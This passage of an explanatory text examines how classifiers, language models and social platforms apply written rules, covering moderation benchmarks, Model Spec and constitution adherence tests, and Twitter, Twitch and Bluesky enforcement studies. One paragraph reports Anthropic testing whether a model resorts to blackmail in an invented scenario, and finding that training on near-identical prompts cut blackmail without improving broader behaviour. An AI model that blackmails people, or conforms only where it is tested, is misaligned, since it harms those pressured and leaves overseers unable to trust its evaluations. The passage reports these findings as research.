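A classifier learns from labelled cases and need never see the written rule, and several different rules may fit the same labels equally well.

Suppose again that Plaza bans ads that guarantee an investment return, and that its reviewers label 1,000 past ads without making a single mistake. The classifier considers two features. *G* is 1 if the ad guarantees a return and 0 if it doesn't, and *N* is 1 if the account is less than 30 days old and 0 if it is older. In this sample, all 500 ads that guarantee a return happen to come from new accounts, and the other 500 all come from older ones. A common type of classifier, logistic regression, calculates

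score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *u* × *G* + *v* × *N*)),

and training adjusts *b*, *u* and *v* until the scores fit the labels. Because *G* and *N* are equal for every ad in the sample, only the sum of *u* and *v* affects the fit. Training usually penalises large weights, often by adding up their squares, and for any given sum the squares are smallest when the two weights are equal. Suppose training therefore arrives at *u* = *v* = 6 and *b* = −6.

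| Type of ad | Number in the sample | The written rule requires | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees a return, new account | 500 | Rejection | 0.998 |
| No guarantee, older account | 500 | Acceptance | 0.002 |
| Guarantees a return, older account | 0 | Rejection | 0.5 |
| No guarantee, new account | 0 | Acceptance | 0.5 |

The classifier gets all 1,000 ads right and would do the same on another 1,000 from the same source. But it gives an established advertiser's ad that guarantees 3% a week the same score as a new florist's ad for roses. Plaza would run both ads at a threshold of 0.95 and reject both at 0.4. No threshold can get both right, although anyone who has read the rule could easily tell them apart.

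Plaza's own software must infer the rule from a finite record, as an outsider would. The loss becomes visible only when the mix of cases changes, for example when fraudsters start buying old accounts. Plaza can prevent it by finding and labelling ads of the two missing types, but whoever decides which examples to collect then helps to write the rule that the software applies.

Changing the written rule doesn't change the classifier either. If Plaza amends its policy to allow ads for government bonds, the classifier will keep rejecting them until someone relabels the old examples and retrains it. A programmer would also have to rewrite a rule in code, but could find the line that needs changing.

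Some developers try to make labels follow the written rules more closely by writing much longer definitions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a separate document for each category of harmful conversation, with over 300 lines on harassment alone. A language model reads the whole document every time it labels a conversation. Each rule resolves a borderline case that would otherwise be left open, and the document is meant to determine the label regardless of the labeller's existing views. This should make labels more consistent, but longer definitions can't add kinds of cases that nobody collected.

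### Giving the policy itself to a language model

A language model that decides cases directly can take account of a new policy as soon as someone adds it to the instructions. To see how well this works, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* The sample had four groups of 1,000: randomly drawn posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities. Two researchers judged each post against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

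The results below are for the random posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the policy, and recall is the share of violations that the system flagged. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

| System | Rules supplied | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | – | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Bluesky's | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
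| Gemma 4 | Bluesky's | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | Bluesky's | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | Bluesky's | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the policy. Bluesky's system found roughly three of them and flagged nothing by mistake, while Gemini found about 18 and wrongly flagged about 15 others. A platform that cares mostly about wrongful removals might prefer Bluesky's result. With so few violations, a single post changes recall by almost four percentage points, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

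The researchers also ran a version of the change test by varying how much of the policy they gave the models. Models given only a short description of each label flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%, so the text affected the models' decisions. But Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use. The researchers substituted those of Hive, a company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels, so even their "full" policy was partly a guess at Bluesky's actual rules.

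Llama Guard was much harder to steer. Its developers had trained it from a general model, Llama 4, to detect a fixed list of harms. When the researchers replaced that list with Bluesky's full policy, its F1 score rose from 0.14 to 0.24, still well below Llama 4's 0.44. Its training labels apparently still influenced its decisions after the instructions changed. Another safety model, Shieldstral, was trained to accept any policy, yet it flagged 34% of the random posts.

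Even a steerable model has to interpret text, and different models can interpret the same text differently. Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, usually gave the same label when they had the same policy. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of it. Gemma labelled a crude sexual insult about Christ as intolerance because it targeted Christians, while Qwen labelled it as rude because of the language. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in such cases, and their agreement was only fair (0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If competent readers can't agree on the right label, the policy arguably leaves room for discretion, and a platform exercises some of that discretion when it chooses a model.

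Models can also misread rules that have only one correct reading. Simpson and colleagues tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers reran each of the seven failed cases ten times, and the model got all 70 wrong. Each time it made a mistake, it rejected an applicant who qualified. When they told it to consider each exemption separately, it wrongly rejected only four applicants but approved 20 who didn't qualify.

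A month later, most of these mistakes had disappeared. The model's error rate on the spacecraft law had fallen from about 10% to 1.5%, although its name and version number were the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved from 96.6% to 100% on an insurance policy in the same way. Stronger models have come out since, and they may make few such errors. But the rule an organisation applies through such a model can still change suddenly, possibly for the worse, even when its policy and software stay the same.

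### How developers' own documents enter training

AI developers also write rules for how their models should behave towards everyone who uses them. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Users and developers who build on the model can't override the highest rules, which mostly prohibit serious harms, but they can override defaults such as tone. In one of OpenAI's test cases, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, whatever happens, and a user asks for three to choose from. The model should write one, because the developer's instruction ranks higher than the user's.

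The Model Spec also contains promises about OpenAI itself, including one that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That promise expressly rules out the kind of unstated objective that Meta's internal documents revealed. It is hard to check by testing a model's answers, because it concerns what the company rewards in training.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between giving a model clear rules to follow and cultivating its judgment. Anthropic mostly prefers judgment because rules can be applied poorly in situations that nobody anticipated. It keeps a few "hard constraints" for behaviour with especially high stakes, where it wants the model to be predictable and easy to test. In Schauer's terms, only these constraints are meant to be fully entrenched.

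Developers use both documents mainly to produce training material, and the model does not consult either one before each answer. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it. Developers train the model on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and further training rewards answers of the preferred kind. In deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, developers train the model on examples of explicit reasoning about the written policy followed by an answer.

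Like a classifier, a language model learns whatever its training rewarded, which may differ from what the document requires. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the Spec, it can accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

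Anthropic found something similar in its own models. It tests whether a model will resort to blackmail in an invented scenario. Training on prompts very similar to the test made blackmail much rarer but did not improve the model's results on a separate, broader assessment. So a model can conform to a rule in every tested case while the rule makes little difference elsewhere. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for its models, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, did carry over to new situations.

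### What tests of adherence have found

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested whether a company's models satisfy its own rules when its own model is the judge, which they considered the bare minimum. They took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution at the time, and 23 from rules that Google DeepMind had written for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow. For each statement, they had a language model write prompts to stress-test it, and kept 20. Anthropic's models complied in 82% of cases on average, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Google's score is the hardest to interpret because its models were tested against rules written for a different system. The researchers also picked prompts to produce a mix of good and bad answers, so these figures don't measure how often the models comply in ordinary use.

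In March 2026, OpenAI published results for its own models in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's models, graded every answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o scored 72%, the later o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The model that did the grading therefore got the highest score. The grading instructions were checked against human labels for sample answers, which makes favouritism less likely but doesn't rule it out. Guo and Wolfe warn that the prompts were everyday requests that didn't try to trick the model, and that older models were at a disadvantage because the test used rules written after their training.

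All these scores measure conformity, and some of it would exist without any document, because a model trained to be helpful and decent will satisfy many rules that ask it to be helpful and decent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives an idea of how much, with a set of 240 questions whose correct answers come from a written constitution. The model Qwen 3.6 answered 94.2% correctly without seeing the constitution and 98.3% with it. Reading the text therefore added at most a few percentage points to the model's score, though the paper may be right to conclude that the constitution determines the correct answers.

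*MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten language models on medical ethics under different written constitutions. Scores for beneficence (acting for the patient's good) started high and barely changed, while scores for justice and respect for patients' autonomy started lower and changed much more. The constitutions seem to have had the most effect on questions that the models' earlier training had left less settled.

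A good test of constraint should therefore focus on rules that a well-behaved model wouldn't follow by default. Anthropic appears to have designed such a test. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary of its method, a second model is briefed on 40 areas where the constitution is specific enough to differ from ordinary good behaviour. It then invents situations where the two conflict, and each conversation is scored from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored "particularly high" on adherence to the constitution. A high score on this kind of test is better evidence of constraint than 94% on questions a model could answer with common sense.

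*SpecEval* includes a rule of this sort. OpenAI's Model Spec said that a refusal should usually be one sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. OpenAI's models mostly complied. Most others did badly, including Anthropic's, which followed the document well overall but tended to explain their refusals at length. General good manners wouldn't lead a model to such an abrupt style, so something specific to OpenAI must explain it. The rule may have shaped the training, or OpenAI's models may have already refused this way and the company wrote the rule to match.

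### Faults in the model and faults in the text

A model may break its developer's rules because the rules themselves are flawed. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. They compared the answers of twelve models and checked those of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three language models voted on whether each of these answers complied.

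On a random sample of 1,000 requests, at least one of the five models failed 23.9% of the time, but all five failed only 1.1% of the time. On requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, those figures rose to 82.1% and 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues take the cases where all five failed as a sign of a problem with the written rules, because if five quite different answers all break them, perhaps no answer could comply.

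The same figures suggest that outright contradictions explain only a small part of the failures. In about 95% of the random requests where some model failed, another OpenAI model gave an answer that the judges accepted, so a compliant answer was available to the model that failed, at least in the judges' view.

The results depend heavily on the judges, however. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. One judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, objected to 48% of answers, and the other two to about 36%. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when a majority of judges had to object, but 49.4% of the time when one objection was enough. Most disagreements arose because the judges interpreted the same words differently. When a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, one judge accepted the outline because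 everything in it was true, while another rejected it because leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate.

In other cases the judges agreed, but the Model Spec was too loose to determine which answer was best. Asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models declined to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. All the answers complied, because the Model Spec left the models to decide whether to offer alternatives.

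Contradictions in a specification can be found by examining its text, without testing how any model behaves. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules and used a language model to search related rules of equal authority for conflicts. For each conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, show that no answer could satisfy both, and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. The model reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Without those requirements, the same model reported 221, of which only three were real. The surrounding exceptions and examples resolve most apparent contradictions.

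In one of the five confirmed contradictions, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed straight into another program. One rule requires the model to translate without comment and another requires it to point out false premises, so the rules do conflict. At least one of the other four contradictions is doubtful. In that case, a mother who has put a child at risk asks the model to say that she isn't a bad mother. One rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery, but an honest answer breaks neither, because the first rule doesn't require reassurance. There may still be more than five contradictions, because the search covered only conflicts that the language model detected between rules of equal rank.

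A rule can also be consistent but badly written. Under the Model Spec, models were supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only generic advice and a disclaimer about their lack of training. In *SpecEval*, several models explained how to perform CPR to a user whose friend had stopped breathing. The judges marked them all as non-compliant, although following the rule more closely would have made them less useful to that user. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording, since the advice might have saved a life.

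Vague and badly worded clauses thus seem to cause more trouble than direct contradictions, though models also break rules that are clear enough. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and says it then changes either the behaviour or the document. Changing the document is the right response to the CPR clause. But adherence scores could also rise because OpenAI has rewritten rules to match what its models already do. OpenAI publishes each version of the document, so outsiders can check for this by testing a new model against the old rules.

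## How closely platforms have been found to follow their own rules

To measure how well a platform enforces a rule, researchers need a fair sample of posts, a judgment about which posts break the rule, and a record of what the platform did about them. Outsiders rarely have all three. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had all three for one day on Twitter (now X). Another team had collected all 375 million public tweets and retweets from 24 hours in September 2022, each about ten minutes after it appeared.

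### One day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues drew 540,000 tweets from this collection, in eight languages and from four countries where most tweets were in English. Three native speakers labelled each tweet, using a codebook based on Twitter's hateful conduct policy. In February 2023, five months after the tweets were posted, the researchers checked which were still online.

The random samples for the eight languages contained 240,000 tweets, of which 706 were hateful. By February, 144 of these, or 20.4%, were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 61 of them. Either Twitter or the users had deleted the other 83 individually, but the data don't show which. Twitter therefore acted on between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets. Explicit calls for violence disappeared at about the same rate, with 12 of 60 gone. Tonneau and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 3.6% of hateful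 English tweets from 2020 were gone after a month, so the low figure probably wasn't peculiar to the day sampled.

The study can't detect anything Twitter removed in the first ten minutes. But a search of the whole collection for nine phrases that call for killing a racial or religious group found five genuine examples, so even crude violations could stay up that long.

Leaving a hateful tweet up didn't necessarily break Twitter's policy either, because the policy said hateful conduct could lead to removal, suspension or reduced visibility. Twitter may have shown some of the hateful tweets it left up to fewer people. The researchers had no view counts, so they compared the likes, replies and shares tweets got in their first ten minutes. Violent hate got no less engagement than similar tweets. Other hate got somewhat less in the language samples but not in the country samples, which is weak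 evidence that Twitter demoted some of it.

### The removal premium

Tweets disappear for many reasons unrelated to hate, such as people deleting things they regret and platforms shutting down networks of fake accounts. Suppose 20% of the posts on Plaza that glorify violence vanish within five months, and so do 20% of the posts about gardening. Plaza's rule against glorifying violence then seems to explain none of the removals.

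A removal premium is the difference between a platform's removal rate for one kind of post and its rate for otherwise similar posts that break no rule. Tonneau and colleagues estimated premiums with a model of roughly this form:

probability of removal = *a* + *b* × hate + *s* × scam + *d* × adult + controls.

Each category is 1 if the tweet belongs to it and 0 if it doesn't, so *b*, *s* and *d* are the premiums. The controls include the tweet's language, whether it is a reply, and the age and follower count of the account.

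| Category | Tweets in the random samples | Gone after five months | Gone because Twitter suspended the author | Removal premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 706 | 20.4% | 8.6% | +0.2 points |
| Scams | 147 | 56.5% | 53.1% | +29 points |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50.0% | 38.2% | +17 points |

The raw rate measures conformity, while the premium is closer to the change test because it uses neutral tweets to estimate what would have happened to the hateful ones if they hadn't been hateful. By that measure, Twitter's hate policy made almost no difference to which tweets stayed online.

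The estimate of 0.2 points comes from the third of the tweets that annotators had also checked for scams and adult content. Across all 240,000 tweets, the premium was 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to +5.6. In the country samples it was 5.5 points, but only 1.3 without India. Another check by the researchers suggests that the policy had some effect. When they compared users with similar accounts and similar other tweets, those who had posted a hateful tweet had 1.7 times the odds of suspension. The absolute difference was small, since Twitter suspended about 9% of those who had posted hate and 8% of the comparison group. For users who had posted scam or adult tweets, the odds were 4.6 times as high.

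A large premium doesn't prove that a platform is enforcing a rule. Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou point out in *Before Blue Birds Became X-tinct* (2023) that Twitter allowed adult content in ordinary posts and banned it only in ads. The 17-point premium for adult tweets therefore can't come from a general ban. Nearly 80% of the adult tweets that disappeared were in Turkish or Arabic, and in the country samples the premium was only about one point. Twitter may have been closing spam networks that happened to use sexual content. Controlling for account details and signs of automation, such as how often an account tweets, reduced the premium by only about a quarter, but those signs won't identify every spam network.

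The scam premium is more robust. It is 26 points in the country samples, but it falls to 16 points if only the 34 tweets that all three annotators called scams are included.

### Whether more moderators would have closed the gap

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persisted because of how Twitter allocated resources, not because of technical limits. In their tests, software couldn't reliably identify hateful tweets on its own, because every classifier either missed much of the hate or flagged many harmless tweets. But half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best classifiers scored highest, so people could find many of them by reading from the top of the list.

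The researchers then simulated this arrangement. They ranked tweets by a combination of hate score and early engagement, and assumed that each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day. They also assumed that three moderators read each tweet, so the team gets through about 267 different tweets a day per moderator. For the size of the team, they used the moderator numbers by language that X reported in 2023 and assumed that 31% of those moderators dealt with hate. Such a team would prevent 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets on average across six languages, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

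Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or $66 million a year at $20 an hour. The same target would cost $21 million in German. For all eight languages it would cost 7.9% of revenue, or about $400 million, largely because classifiers rank Arabic and Turkish tweets so poorly. These sums are fairly low because few people see most hateful tweets. Two-thirds received no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% attracted 80% of all engagement. Finding 80% of the hateful English tweets, rather than preventing 80% of exposure, would cost 8.2% of revenue.

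The simulation is good evidence that Twitter could have done much better, but weaker evidence about what held it back. If a shortage of moderators was the main cause, Twitter should have removed more hate in the languages where it had more moderators. The reported workforce could have reviewed about 25% of hateful German tweets and 1% of Spanish ones, yet 16% of the German tweets and 18% of the Spanish ones were gone. This comparison is only suggestive, because the samples are small enough to miss a real difference between languages of up to about 20 percentage points.

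A second reason for doubt is that hateful tweets with more early engagement were, if anything, slightly less likely to disappear from Twitter. A company with too few moderators would do best to have them review the posts that most people see. Twitter's choice of what to review may therefore have mattered as much as the number of reviewers, and extra staff working through the same queue might have changed little.

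A better classifier also reduces the number of people needed, so money and technique are hard to separate. Arabic would take at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result. The cost estimates leave out management, training and software. They also assume that reviewers act quickly and make no mistakes, although the study's own trained annotators reached only moderate agreement (0.50, where 1 is perfect). But the estimates assume three reviewers per tweet, which is probably more than platforms use. With one reviewer, the estimated cost for English falls to 0.4% of revenue.

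Tonneau and colleagues compare the cost of moderation with the largest fine under the UK's Online Safety Act, 10% of worldwide revenue, and conclude that such fines already make moderation the rational choice if regulators enforce them. This depends heavily on enforcement, because a purely profit-driven company would spend 1.3% of revenue to avoid a 10% fine only if the spending cut its chance of being fined by more than 13 percentage points.

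The tweets date from about five weeks before Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, and the researchers checked them once, after the purchase. They attribute the results mainly to the old team, which was in charge for the first month, when they think most enforcement happens. None of the hateful tweets came from accounts that Musk's company is known to have reinstated. But because the researchers checked only once, they can't tell when a tweet disappeared. The staffing figures date from after heavy job cuts, so the 24.5% may understate what the 2022 workforce could have done. The removal rates are not evidence of how X enforces its rules today.

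### Twitch's filter and the words it responds to

Twitch, a live-streaming site, lets streamers turn on AutoMod, a program that holds suspect chat messages for a moderator to check. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up channels that nobody else could see and used automated accounts to send them more than 107,000 messages from four research collections of hateful and harmless text. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages. It flagged 41% of those in a collection designed to fool classifiers, but only 6% or 7% of those in two collections of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation.

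The researchers then tested what AutoMod was responding to. They took 110 offensive messages that it had let through, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the group's name in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod blocked all 110. They also had a language model write harmless sentences that used sensitive terms in an educational or empowering way. Twitch's guidelines allow certain words "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment" when the intent is clear, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

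Twitch's stated rule bans behaviour motivated by hatred, but its AutoMod filter seems to judge messages mostly by vocabulary. Under the stated rule, AutoMod is right to block an insult that contains a slur, but wrong to let polite bigotry through or to block people who reclaim a slur for their own group.

The 22% is not the share of hate that Twitch removes, because streamers decide whether to use AutoMod, and human moderators can also delete messages and ban people. Two of the four collections were synthetic, and none was a sample of real Twitch chat. The word-swapping test is better evidence because it compares versions of the same message that differ by only one term.

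### Adult ads on Twitter

Vekaria and colleagues examined 34,606 ads that ran on Twitter between July and December 2022 (*Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, 2025). Nearly 38% of the ads broke Twitter's ban on adult content. Twitter removed about 63% of those, compared with roughly 9% of the rest.

The raw difference of 54 points is far larger than anything Twitter achieved against hate. It doesn't control for the type of account, and some of the 9% may have broken other rules. Still, a gap that large suggests the ban, or something closely connected with it, affected which ads stayed up. But enforcement was far from consistent. More than a third of the adult ads remained, results varied between languages, and Twitter treated some nearly identical ads differently.

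### Bluesky's public record

Bluesky publishes each label its moderation service attaches to a post, such as "porn", "threat" or "rude". The app then hides the post, shows a warning or displays it as usual, depending on the label and the user's settings. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 10.6 million of these labels from 2025. They also judged 2,000 posts themselves, half of them labelled by Bluesky and half drawn at random from the whole network.

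They agreed that 83.7% of the labelled posts were harmful. Agreement was 100% for posts labelled "porn" but only 51% for those labelled "rude". They found 27 harmful posts among the 1,000 random posts, and Bluesky had labelled six of them (22%). With so few cases, the true figure could be between about 11% and 41%. Majumdar and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, found that Bluesky had labelled 12% of the harmful posts in their own random sample.

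Half of Bluesky's "porn" labels appeared within 5.5 seconds of the post, so software must have applied them. The median delay for "rude", which moderators apply by hand, was 8.4 days. Ten of the 27 harmful posts fell into categories handled by software, which caught six of them. Moderators were responsible for the other 17 and caught none, probably because they mostly look at posts that somebody has reported.

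Singh and colleagues could also examine why the software missed harmful posts, because Bluesky had published the code that turns a classifier's scores into labels. An image gets the "self-harm" label, for example, if it scores at least 0.96 for self-harm. The researchers took 336 labelled images and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. They judged that 36 of these posts were harmful and that both Bluesky and the published code had missed them. In 22 cases the classifier had detected something relevant but scored it below the threshold. In the other 14 it gave high scores only in categories that Bluesky's code did not use, such as general suggestiveness. Bluesky released the code in 2024 and may have changed it since, but the published version reproduced 93% of the labels in the test.

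### Different readings of the same rule

In all four studies, the researchers had to decide which items broke a rule, and the platform may have read the rule differently. If Twitter's staff thought most of the 706 tweets were merely rude, leaving them up would have followed the policy as they understood it.

Tonneau and colleagues have the best evidence against disagreement as the explanation for the low removal rate. If disagreement explained it, Twitter should have removed more of the clearest cases. But 21% of the tweets that one annotator considered hateful were gone, compared with 23% of those that two did and 20% of those that all three did. The size of the premium also limits how much disagreement can explain. If Twitter agreed with the annotators about only half of the tweets, and its policy affected only those, the effect on them would be twice the overall premium. The top of the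 premium's confidence interval is 5.6 points, so the policy would have raised the removal rate of tweets that Twitter itself considered hateful by about 11 points at most, which is still a modest difference.

Shukla and colleagues relied on labels from people who weren't applying Twitch's guidelines. To partly address this, they looked separately at real social media posts that every annotator had found offensive, and Twitch's AutoMod filter flagged only 19% of them. They also gave the guidelines to several language models, which caught far more of the hateful messages than AutoMod did, so the guidelines seem to cover much of what AutoMod missed.

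The problem hardly affects the comparison of nearly identical ads on Twitter. If Twitter removes one of two such ads and keeps the other, at least one of those decisions is probably wrong on any reading of the rule, unless the ads differed in a way the researchers couldn't see.

The objection is most serious for Bluesky. Its public definitions are at most a sentence long, and the researchers judged each post without the conversation around it. They agreed with 91% of Bluesky's labels on posts that started a conversation but only 72% of its labels on replies. Nearly all the "rude" posts they checked were replies, so the 51% may reflect missing context as much as mistakes by Bluesky's moderators.

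### Where enforcement was strongest

Comparing how often each platform acted on violations with how often it acted on everything else gives a rough equivalent of the removal premium for all four studies.

| Platform and rule | Acted on violations | Acted on other items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, hate (accounts suspended) | 8.4% | 8.2% | 0.2 points |
| Twitch's AutoMod, hate | 22% | 16% | 6 points |
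| Bluesky, all harmful posts | 22% | 0% | 22 points |
| Twitter, adult ads | 63% | 9% | 54 points |

The samples differ too much for small gaps between rows to mean anything. AutoMod's best result came from the collection designed to fool classifiers, where it flagged 41% of the hateful messages but also 41% of the harmless ones, so its decisions there were no better than chance.

Platforms did best with sexual images, scams and explicit slurs, perhaps because these are easier to detect. Software can recognise a naked body without knowing who is talking to whom, whereas recognising an insult may require reading the whole conversation. Ease of detection explains the result for scams less well. Annotators who read the text of tweets agreed much less about which were scams (0.25 on average across the languages) than about which contained adult content (0.71), yet Twitter removed scams more often.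 It may have used other clues, since many spam accounts are new and have few followers.

Commercial interest is another possible explanation. A scam tweet earns the platform no advertising fee and may drive users away, so removing it serves both the rule and the business. Meta's scammers, by contrast, paid for their ads. Removing hate would conflict more with the business than removing scam tweets, because people who post hate are often established users and, as Tonneau and colleagues note, divisive content tends to increase engagement. The pattern on Twitter fits this explanation, but the researchers had no internal documents like those from Meta, and hate is also harder for software to recognise, which could also explain the pattern. Adult ads fit the commercial explanation less well, because Twitter gave up revenue when it removed them, though it may have been protecting its income from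 other advertisers, who wouldn't want their brands to appear beside pornography.

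## Whether the reason given for a decision is the reason it was made

A platform that enforces a rule against only some of the people who break it can give each person it punishes a true reason without explaining why it chose them. Suppose Plaza bans the resale of concert tickets above face value, and 4,000 of its sellers break this rule in one month. Plaza suspends 12 of them. One is Ana, who sold two tickets at a profit. A week before her suspension, she posted a popular video about scam ads on Plaza. Her notice cites the resale rule.

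### Cited, justifying and causal reasons

The cited reason is the one the decision-maker gives, here a breach of the resale rule. A justifying reason would make the decision correct under the rules, whether or not anyone thought of it. Ana did break the rule, and the policy allows suspension for that, so the cited reason also justifies the decision. The causal reason is whatever led Plaza to suspend her. Perhaps a manager disliked the video and told staff to search Ana's account for a breach.

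If so, the breach and the video were both causes, since Plaza would not have suspended Ana if either had been missing. The breach allowed Plaza to suspend her, but it can't explain why Plaza suspended her when 3,988 sellers who committed the same breach kept their accounts.

Suppose 20 of the 4,000 sellers had criticised Plaza in public, and Plaza suspended 10 of them but only two of the other 3,980. The rates are 50% and 0.05%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. There may still be an innocent explanation. Critics attract more viewers, which probably leads to more reports from users, so a company that acted only on reports would suspend more critics even if nobody there minded criticism. An investigator could check this by comparing the critics with other sellers whom users had reported about as often.

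Plaza might reply that a driver can't get out of a speeding ticket by pointing to faster cars, because the police can't stop everyone. That is a fair answer if Plaza picked the 12 sellers at random or handled reports in the order they arrived. If it picked them for their criticism, it used the resale rule to punish them for something that none of its rules forbid.

Cited and causal reasons can also differ without bad faith. A tired reviewer may remove a post that violates one clause but select another from the menu by mistake. A pretext is a cited reason chosen to hide the causal one.

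### The bouncer problem

Ana knows what her notice says and what she did. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove that this isn't enough to detect a pretext. They imagine a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but gives a false reason, such as their white shoes. Someone given that reason can see that their shoes are white.

The proof divides the facts about a person into those the operator of a system is willing to admit using and those it wants to hide, for legal or commercial reasons. The person sees one decision and one explanation. They can check that the explanation describes them accurately and that it fits the decision. The argument then runs as follows:

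1. The operator refuses someone under its real rule, which uses a hidden fact.
2. It looks for a substitute rule that uses only admissible facts and also refuses this person.
3. Such a rule always exists. If nothing better is available, the operator can use a rule that refuses anyone whose admissible facts exactly match this person's and accepts everyone else.
4. The operator explains the substitute rule. The explanation describes the person accurately and fits the decision.
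5. An honest operator that really used the substitute rule would have given the same decision and the same explanation.
6. So nothing this person has seen can tell them which operator they are dealing with.

The fallback in step 3 would produce an odd explanation, roughly "because it's you", but the operator has many other rules to choose from. Exactly half of the possible rules based on admissible facts refuse this person, because reversing all the answers of a rule that accepts them gives one that refuses them, and vice versa. Le Merrer and Trédan also give a practical method for decision trees, which are flow charts of questions. It deletes every question about a hidden fact and keeps the branch this person would have followed.

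The proof shows that an operator that picks its explanation after refusing someone can always find one that fits the case. An accurate description of the person's case is therefore very weak evidence about why they were refused. This doesn't imply that most explanations are false.

### Comparing several people's explanations

Suppose a bouncer says he turned someone away for wearing white shoes. His explanation fails if he lets in somebody else with white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they match on every admissible fact but receive different decisions. A rule that used only admissible facts would treat them alike, so an incoherent pair proves that the decisions also depended on something else. Conversely, if an inadmissible fact affects decisions, changing it alone must alter the result for some possible person, and the two versions of that person form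 an incoherent pair.

Suppose Plaza says its suspensions depend only on ticket resale and account age. Ana compares her notice with those of three other sellers.

| Seller | Resold above face value | Account age | Decision | Plaza's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 3 years | Suspended | Resold tickets above face value |
| Ben | Yes | 3 years | Kept | Long-established account |
| Cem | No | 10 days | Suspended | Account too new |
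| Dee | No | 3 years | Kept | No breach |

Each explanation is true of the seller who received it, and Ana's is consistent with Cem's and Dee's. Ana would discover the contradiction only by talking to Ben, because no rule based on resale and account age alone can suspend her and keep him.

The sellers still don't know why the two decisions differed. Ana's video may be the reason, but a software update between the decisions or a harmless factor that Plaza forgot to mention would produce the same table. The proof assumes one fixed program and a complete list of admissible facts. A company whose reviewers make mistakes will also produce some incoherent pairs by accident.

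Most real platforms also claim less in their notices than Plaza does here. "You broke the resale rule" doesn't imply that everyone who breaks it loses their account, so Plaza could answer that it never noticed Ben. That answer fails if someone had reported Ben for the same thing and Plaza decided to do nothing.

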